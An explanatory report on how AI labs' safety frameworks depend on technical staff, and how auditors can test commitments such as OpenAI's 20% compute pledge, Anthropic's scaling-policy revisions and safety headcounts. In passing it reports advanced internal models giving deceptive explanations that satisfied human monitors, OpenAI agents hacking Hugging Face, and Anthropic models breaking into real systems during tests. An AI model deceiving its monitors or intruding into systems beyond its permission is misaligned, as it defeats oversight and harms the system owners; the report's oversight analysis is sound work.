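# How technical staff determine whether an AI lab's safety commitments are carried out, and how outsiders can check

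## Why safety rules depend on the people who build the models

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Since September 2023 such companies have been publishing safety frameworks. Each framework lists the model capabilities the company would consider dangerous (helping a novice make a biological weapon, for example), the tests it will run for them, and the safeguards it will put in place before it goes further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

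The frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. Whether a framework is voluntary or required by law, people have to run the tests, read the results and, if necessary, delay the release. Most of these people are technical staff, meaning the researchers and engineers who train, test, secure and release models. Many of them do not have "safety" in their job title.

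### Who does what

| Staff | Ordinary work | What a safety framework needs from them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Train the base model on very large amounts of text and other data | Notice of big training runs, and saved intermediate versions to test |
| Post-training | Turn the base model into a usable product with further training | Special versions for the testers, and a warning when an update makes the model much stronger |
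| Infrastructure | Run the chips and software that everyone else uses | Computing time for tests, sealed environments to run them in, and logs |
| Evaluation | Measure what the model can do | Tests for dangerous capabilities, with a written result |
| Alignment | Study whether a model follows human intentions, and how to make it do so | Evidence about how the model behaves when it has a chance to cheat or hide something |
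| Safeguards | Build the filters and monitoring that block misuse | Protections that work on release day, and an honest measure of how easily users get round them |
| Security | Keep thieves away from the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Protection that matches the model's capabilities |

Companies divide safety work among teams differently. OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts and measures catastrophic risks, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that write usage policies and monitor models in use. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from several parts of the company, evaluates risk levels and safeguards.

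Safety teams cannot do without the people who train the models. Anthropic's policy as of late 2025, since replaced, called for a full round of tests once a model had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The staff who train the model are the ones who know those figures. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. Staff may have to build a separate variant for this, probably in the same weeks that the product is due.

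### One rule, from text to practice

Take an invented rule: a company promises to test every new model for dangerous capability before release. It has real relatives. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* the company undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. (In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a new version was on the way.)

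The invented rule needs someone who answers for it if the test does not happen. Anthropic's 2025 policy named a Responsible Scaling Officer, while Magic, a company that builds coding models, gave the testing to its engineering team. But the person responsible can leave, and the post can be vacant for a time. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the execution of its framework. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the duties included building threat models and running capability evaluations. Someone may have been covering the work while the post was open. But the published framework was the same whether the post was open or filled, so readers could not tell from the text alone whether anyone held it.

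The owner then needs time and computing power, and the product competes for both. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which gives some idea of how much a serious safeguard can require. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* cites a Fortune report, which found that an earlier OpenAI safety team never got the computing power the company had promised it. Time is harder to check from outside, because a company that gives its testers only three days has still tested before release. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned in autumn 2026. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", in an essay covered by The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

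The words "before release" also leave a gap, because staff may use a model inside the company for months before any customer does. The invented rule doesn't cover that period, so a company could follow it and still run a dangerous model on its own network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections.

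Next, the test has to be good, and a weak one is the least obvious way for the rule to fail, because it produces a low score just as a harmless model does. Testers have to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They train away its refusals, give it tools and write careful instructions, as a determined attacker would. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison commit to elicitation of this kind. OpenAI's is one of them, and the company treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The models' own behaviour is also making testing harder. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios, the most advanced internal systems have shown signs of giving deceptive explanations that satisfy human monitors.

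*Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* distinguishes organisations that seem generally trustworthy from those with the specific competence to develop dangerous AI safely. A well-intentioned evaluation team can easily seem trustworthy and still lack that competence. Robinson made a similar complaint about OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as writing that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct".

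Even when a test is sound, someone has to report a bad result to a person who would rather not hear it. Amazon's framework sends such results to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. A tester in that position might rerun the test, or write "inconclusive" where "dangerous" would be fairer. The people who supervise management also don't always learn that a rule has been broken. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. By that account, before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, it found out for itself that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the company's Deployment Safety Board.

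Finally, the people in charge have to act on the report. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers or their delegates, and Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist. This isn't improper, since someone has to weigh the evidence. But a word like "sufficiently" leaves a lot of room for judgment, and executives can overrule their testers without changing the policy. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company pauses training or withholds models when it needs to slow down, and Anthropic told Axios that it may delay releases even at a cost. Outsiders get better evidence from seeing a company give up a release than from either statement.

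A safety rule works only if it has an owner, adequate resources, a good test, an honest report, and a decision consistent with that report. If each of these five steps held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would work about 59% of the time. In practice the steps are probably not independent, because a tight launch date puts pressure on the testing, the reporting and the decision at once.

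### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can easily read a lab's safety framework, but it is harder for them to check the steps behind it. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes a June 2024 open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. They wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about the adequacy of their protective measures, with weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They added that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

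SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and results with each new model, and to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also bars retaliation against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. Still, a company can publish an accurate summary without disclosing how many days the testers had, which version of the model they received, or who objected. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a safeguard's weak points would help an attacker.

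Outsiders depend on the staff for much of what they learn, but the staff are not neutral observers, because they both carry out the rules and press management to change them. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes how employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to discuss organising after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned in September 2026. Some urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, and one group took the name Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. The public had little other information about these models because it had no access to them.

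In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which the company's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. The three allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public statements do not settle who is right, but either way OpenAI has lost two people who knew the incident at first hand. The company says it remains committed to bringing in third-party evaluators, but the dismissed employees' former colleagues now have a new reason to be careful about talking to outsiders.

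### Two views of the workforce

People disagree about how far a conscientious workforce protects the public. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist with more than a decade of AI investments, treats the staff as society's first and last line of defence. It argues that a company has to listen to people it cannot replace. One technologist told the essay's author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model (this is anecdotal), and standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. The essay adds that staff know which fixes would work, can act faster than a legislature, and have less reason than executives to maximise the share price at all costs. It concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign.

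Its most dramatic example fits its case poorly, because it shows that employees can have power over a company without using it to promote safety. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the staff threatened to leave en masse and got him reinstated. This defeated the body that was supposed to supervise management, the same board that had learned about the protocol breach.

The scarcity may not last either. Anthropic has said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. A company that needs fewer employees depends on the consent of fewer people. However, the figure is self-reported and measures lines of code, so it does not show that Anthropic could do without the few researchers who decide what to build.

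*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a company with two options. One carries a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. The other is certain to cost the company 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would choose the first, because it would lose no more from the end of the world than from bankruptcy, and a 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss than a certain loss of 20%. The company could make this choice even if every employee preferred the safer option.

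This could happen through hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10% but people's estimates of it vary widely. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to be acceptable, everyone inside will sincerely believe the gamble is fine. It could also happen because refusing alone achieves little, since an employee who refuses loses the job and a replacement does the work. A company could also miss a danger because information is split up. If seeing the danger requires three facts and three separate teams know one each, no team sees it. The post presents these examples to show that such a company could exist, not to describe a real one.

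An OpenAI employee who replied to the post said selective hiring was "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and many who care a lot become stressed and leave. The employee thought that compartmentalised information probably mattered little and that people did not really get fired for caring about such risks. This comment dates from the time of GPT-5, well before the dismissals of 2026. Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that staff may know the work is risky but do it anyway because they believe a worse company would take their employer's place. People at several rival companies seem to believe this about their own, so some of them must be wrong. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic. He wrote that he had repeatedly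 seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not give his reasons for leaving.

The same trouble can easily arise as a written commitment is put into practice, even if nobody has a bad motive. The evaluator may run the test in the time available, the manager may keep to the schedule, and the executive may rely on a two-page summary, each doing the job as described. Hasnas (2019), writing about companies in general, disputes that such a "responsibility deficit" is a real problem. He argues that damages, fines and lost reputation are enough to stop people from hiding behind a corporation. That seems right for ordinary harms, but it is much less convincing for a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

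The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. The LessWrong essay grants that each refusal sets the company back, through delay and a less skilled replacement, and the Brookings essay rests on the belief that this setback is enormous. Its size surely depends on who refuses. The scarce workers Brookings describes are those who can make models more capable. A company may find it much easier to lose an evaluator whose findings mainly delay launches, so the staff with the most power to enforce a safety rule may well have no formal safety duties.

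## Turning a published commitment into claims that can be checked

To check whether a company kept a safety promise, an auditor first has to establish what the company promised. Company announcements mix promises with hopes, descriptions of current practice and appeals for job applicants, and even an explicit promise usually leaves out something the auditor needs. The auditor can address this by rewriting each promise as a set of small claims that could be confirmed or refuted by reading a document or asking an employee.

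### From a sentence to a set of claims

The auditor starts by copying the company's exact words, with the date and version. Newspapers, politicians and the company's own executives shorten promises when they repeat them, which can change the meaning. The auditor also needs a saved copy because the original may disappear. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed hundreds of company documents for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found that companies often retire old pages or bury important ones several layers deep.

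The next step is to separate promises from intentions. "We will" and "we commit to" introduce promises, while "we aim", "we plan" and "we expect" introduce intentions. The difference is easy to miss in a long document. In October 2024, Anthropic published a detailed list of future security measures, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access to model weights. It introduced the list as "non-binding descriptions" of its plans, although the measures look like obligations. An auditor can ask what happened to each measure, but Anthropic would not be breaking a promise if it left one out.

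For each real promise, the auditor writes down:

- the owner, who has to answer for it
- the trigger, meaning the event that brings it into force
- the resource it needs, such as staff, money or computing power
- the deadline
- the evidence that would exist if the company kept it
- the staff who would know

For a particular model, the hypothetical rule about testing before release becomes four claims: a named person ordered the tests, the testers finished on a certain date, that date came before the release, and the version they tested was at least as capable as the one customers got. The evaluation team would know the dates, but perhaps only the post-training team would know whether the model improved after the tests.

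A promise can't be checked as written if nobody can think of a record that keeping it would produce. The best time to discover this is the day the company publishes the promise, when a journalist or regulator can still ask what the company meant.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", where "compute" means computing power. Further down the page, it said it would devote the 20% to superintelligence alignment "over the next four years". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

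| Question | What OpenAI published | What an auditor would ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Nobody named for the allocation; Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the team | The executive who approves compute budgets |
| Trigger | None, since the promise took effect at once | The date of the first allocation |
| Resource | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | The total on that date, and whether it included chips on order |
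| Deadline | Four years, so July 2027 | A schedule for each quarter |
| Evidence | None promised | Budgets, requests for chips, refusals and usage logs |
| Staff who would know | Not stated | Team leads, infrastructure engineers, and the executives who ruled on requests |

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

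It was still difficult to show that OpenAI had broken its commitment. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could give the team very little for three years and still be on schedule.

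The base of the percentage also caused trouble. Suppose a company has secured 100,000 chips when it promises 20% of them, and has a million some years later. The 20,000 chips it owes are then only 2% of its total. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported, in passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, that four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for work that made money.

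That estimate alone does not prove a breach, because it may use a later and larger total than the promise did. But OpenAI's compute would have had to grow at least tenfold in under a year for 2% of the new total to equal 20% of the old one, which seems very unlikely. Kahn's sources also used the same base as the promise, comparing the team's share with the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

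OpenAI also didn't specify in its promise who would provide the chips. Sutskever and Leike led the team, but other executives controlled the budget. Sutskever stopped directing the team after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and the sources said he had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. All of the sources agreed that there was a shortage. Five said access got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said the trouble had been there from the start.

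This came out after Leike resigned and wrote publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and then through people who talked to a reporter anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares. None of it came from a company report. Budget records could have settled the matter, but OpenAI did not publish them or respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that the company was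 committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

Altman introduced this version of the commitment with "as we said last july", but it differs from what OpenAI had said. "Safety efforts" could include the filters on ChatGPT, whereas the 2023 announcement described the team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current models. He also left out "secured to date", so his version, read literally, is a bigger promise. Outsiders have left out the same phrase. The newsletter Tech Brew, for example, wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had pledged "a fifth of its computing power" to the team.

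There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not get 20%, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as literally worded, because other teams' alignment work might count and the four years do not end until July 2027. If OpenAI had published a schedule of quarterly allocations, most of this doubt would have been removed, and the team's members could have shown within months that the company was behind.

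### Scoring companies on what they disclose

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. The commitments include red-teaming (testing models by attacking them), protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. Wang and colleagues turned them into a scorecard, using a method close to an auditor's.

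The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies, giving 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole group discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

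The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores.

One indicator directly concerns technical staff. The companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues awarded the point if a company identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection got the point, although OpenAI and Anthropic had the highest total scores.

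The scores measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what a company does. A company that protects its model weights well scores zero if it doesn't disclose how. The average for watermarking and related measures was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or images received those points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour seemed to contradict them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

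The researchers deliberately ignored leaks and press reports, so a company could largely control its score through what it published. Kahn's article appeared seven months before their cut-off date but could not have lowered OpenAI's score, and OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research.

The individual figures also need care. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference matches the effect of one company's score, Palantir's, which is zero in the text but full marks in the detailed scores. With either figure, the conclusion that most companies disclosed nothing on the subject still holds.

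An auditor can use such a scorecard to decide what evidence to ask a company for, since each zero marks an item for which the company has shown none. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as completion, and that companies report publicly on what they did. They praise a page where Anthropic lists each of its voluntary commitments next to the actions it has taken. The page is only the company's own account, but an auditor can use it to see which actions to look for.

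### Tracking changes to the text

Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so an auditor needs every version. The auditor looks for each promise from the old version in the new one and marks it as kept, weakened, strengthened or gone. Definitions and footnotes deserve as much attention as the main rules. The auditor also notes the reason the company gave for the changes and which models it was about to release.

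Anthropic helps readers track changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its website lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, gives reasons for the changes, and links to a marked-up comparison with the previous text for four of them. Version 3.0, by far the largest change, has no marked-up comparison because it was a complete rewrite, so readers have to compare the texts themselves.

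Small edits can matter too. In May 2025 Anthropic described version 2.2 as a minor revision that amended a footnote. The footnote listed the attackers that one of the company's security standards did not have to stop. The old wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, a much larger group that presumably includes many of an AI company's engineers.

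Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the pledge to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the earlier rule as requiring Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes slightly softer original wording, in which the company said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

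Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

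Critics can reply that Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the lab at a disadvantage. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison helps the critics, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast knowing that he would want to get free once he heard the Sirens.

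Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In place of the old pledge, the new policy calls for published roadmaps of safety goals and regular risk reports. Some of those goals are easier to check than the pledge, which depended on what counted as adequate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of them, including one to write an internal report on how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. That goal can be checked by whether the report exists, though outsiders cannot read it.

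Anthropic's commitments about pausing are now much harder to check. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", and checking such commitments requires facts about other companies as well as Anthropic. Version 3.1 then clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and nothing Anthropic does could violate this clarification.

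OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Outsiders can at least look for the announcement. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

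An auditor should compare the full texts of the old and new versions and not rely on a company's summary of what it changed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained about a change he could not find in the company's list of revisions. By his reading, OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

### Broken promises and withdrawn ones

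A company breaks a promise if it acts against the version in force at the time, and withdraws the promise if it changes the text first. An auditor can tell which happened by dating the conduct and finding the version that applied that day. The distinction can also matter legally under SB 53.

A commitment is easier to check when it contains a number and a date. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy, and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The delay was trivial, but it still broke the commitment because the three-month limit was in force at the time. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was harder to check because it had a number but no date before 2027.

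By contrast, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. It published the new text and its reasons for the change only on the day the policy took effect, so outsiders had no time to object beforehand. People may also have relied on the old text. GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on frameworks of this kind.

Employees rely on promises too. In a passage thezvi quotes, Leike told The New Yorker that the Superalignment announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool". When he later complained about the missing compute, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. thezvi objects in particular to a company volunteering a promise, letting people act on it and then calling it unrealistic. OpenAI never formally withdrew the 20% compute commitment, and its leaders continued to affirm it in broader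 terms. An auditor should record such a change separately, because no revised document shows when the meaning changed.

Withdrawing a commitment may also hide an earlier breach, if its trigger had already been met. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, but wrote that ruling out the threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. An auditor would want to see the test records from those weeks and talk to the people who made the judgment, although Anthropic's statement is not evidence of a breach.

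## Counting the safety staff and finding out what they can decide

An auditor who wants to question the people behind a safety decision first has to find out who they are, which can be hard even at a company with a detailed framework. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, pointed out that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the work of the Safety Advisory Group without naming its members. Counting the people who work on safety is simpler, but the count depends heavily on who is included as safety staff, and it doesn't show what any of them can decide.

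### One company, three headcounts

In a hypothetical company with 2,000 technical staff, 60 people (3%) have "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles. If the auditor also counts everyone in evaluation, safeguards and security, the total rises to 150 (7.5%). Only 12 people (0.6%) can delay a release.

A critic could accurately quote the 3%, and the company's press office the 7.5%. The count of 60 people is a fair measure of the share of its workforce that the company gives to safety research, provided their job titles match their work. The count of 150 is a better guide to whether the company has enough people to carry out its framework, which needs tests, filters and protected model weights as well as research. However, it includes some people any software company would employ, such as engineers who protect customers' payment details.

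The 12 matter most for judging whether a bad test result would change anything. They have stop authority, the recognised right to hold up a training run or a release. The auditor should ask whether each of them can act alone, who can overrule them, and when one of them last held up a run or release. If all 12 sit on a committee that decides by majority, no single member can stop either one. The 12 may also have little overlap with the 60. They could be executives and heads of engineering who read a summary of the tests the night before launch.

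Part-time work complicates the count. If 40 of the 150 spend only half their time on safety, the company has the equivalent of 130 full-time safety staff, or 6.5% of its technical staff. Growth in headcount can also mislead. If the company doubles to 4,000 technical staff while the number with safety titles goes from 60 to 80, it can truthfully announce that it has a third more safety staff, although their share has fallen from 3% to 2%.

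### Where the numbers come from

| Source | Useful for | Likely bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company statements | Total staff, reorganisations and the reasons for them | The company chooses what counts as "safety" and when to count |
| Team pages | Names, and how a team describes its job | Pages go out of date, and a small team can end without an announcement |
| Author lists on papers and system cards | People who did research or ran tests | They include outside collaborators and brief helpers, and miss most security staff |
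| Job adverts | Vacancies, duties and reporting lines | An advert shows an intention, and the company may never fill the post |
| Professional profiles | Arrivals, departures and moves between teams | People update them late, choose flattering titles, or keep no profile at all |
| Former staff | Who had influence, and which teams got what they asked for | Their direct knowledge stops when they leave, and unhappy people may be more willing to talk |

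A sensible way for an auditor to combine these methods is to build a list of names from author lists and profiles, ask former staff who is missing, and then give the list to the company to correct. The company will probably be quicker to add people than to remove them, so the auditor should ask what each added person has worked on in the past three months.

Professional profiles can show staff changes before the company announces them. In April 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of preparedness, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given up management three weeks earlier and become an intern on a healthcare team. When Obsolete asked, a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all governance. Sandhini Agarwal had already chaired the group for two months.

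*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April. He said about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, only about 16 were left. That is a loss of 47%, although Obsolete's *End of an Era* later reported a loss of more than half.

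Kokotajlo's count has limits. He gave it four months after leaving OpenAI, and he did not include people who worked on the safety of current models. Some of the remaining staff had also moved to other teams where they could do similar work. But Goldman names ten of those who left, so outsiders could check much of the estimate against public profiles. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and did not offer a different number.

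The company was also growing fast. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had 770 employees when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and 1,700 in October 2024. Thirty people out of 770 is 3.9%, and 16 out of 1,700 is 0.9%. This comparison is rough because the dates don't quite match and the totals include lawyers and salespeople. Still, if Kokotajlo's numbers are close to right, the share of staff working on AGI safety fell by much more than half.

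### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Between May 2024 and February 2026 OpenAI closed three teams that the press described as safety or alignment teams. They did quite different work.

OpenAI's Superalignment research team ended in May 2024 as both its leaders left. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the members into its wider research to help meet its safety goals, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. The company said the integration had begun weeks earlier, before the public heard about it.

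OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could handle AI that equals or surpasses human intellect, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. Its head, Miles Brundage, left because he thought his research would have more impact outside the company. Quartz reported that he wrote that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and the others would join other teams.

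OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quoted him as saying the team's research was "wrapping up". According to Particle's *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, OpenAI called the change routine and said the members would do similar work elsewhere, but did not say where.

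According to Data Phoenix, much of the Mission Alignment team's job was to explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and the team also checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Anyone counting safety researchers by job title would have included these staff. Data Phoenix gives the team's size as "six-to-seven", so outsiders could not determine the exact headcount even for a team this small.

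An auditor should therefore ask what work stopped when each of the three safety teams closed, because the number of closures alone is a poor summary of the record. Closing Mission Alignment probably did little to reduce OpenAI's ability to test or secure a model. Closing Superalignment was more serious because the company lost a dedicated research team, although some of the work continued elsewhere.

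OpenAI replaced the head of its preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024 and moved him to work on AI reasoning. Candela succeeded him, and after Candela stepped down, the company divided the work among several teams. By December 2025 it was again advertising for a head of preparedness, which suggests that it still wanted one person in charge. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at a certain point Mądry had been the only person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". This is one person's judgment, which OpenAI would surely dispute. If it was even roughly true, moving Mądry mattered more than a dozen ordinary departures, and it would hardly have shown up in a headcount.

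### Anthropic's temporary move of engineers

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers also rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

The post is dated August 31, 2026, shortly after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, but the move came earlier and was not a response to those incidents. It began in early April, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. Anyone who added 150 people to Anthropic's security staff on the day of the post would have included engineers, most of whom had gone back to building products. At the invented company, a move of this size would double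 the wider count from 150 to 300 and then halve it again within months.

The episode is better evidence of the security team's influence than of its size. Anthropic writes that the team directed the effort, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. A security team that can interrupt research has real power, whatever its size. The executives presumably backed it, and an auditor would want to know who gave the order and whether the team could interrupt research again without their backing. The post doesn't list the conditions each team had to meet before resuming its other work, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

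Anthropic admits that the extra people's work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, which is where the incidents happened. Another safeguard had failed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A headcount could have looked reassuring throughout those eleven months, because a large safeguards team could have been working hard while the filters were off.

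### Spreading the work or keeping it together

Google and Meta have also broken up or scattered safety and responsibility teams. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the companies all argue safety work does more good when it is spread throughout a company than when it is kept in a separate team. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources and a say in decisions.

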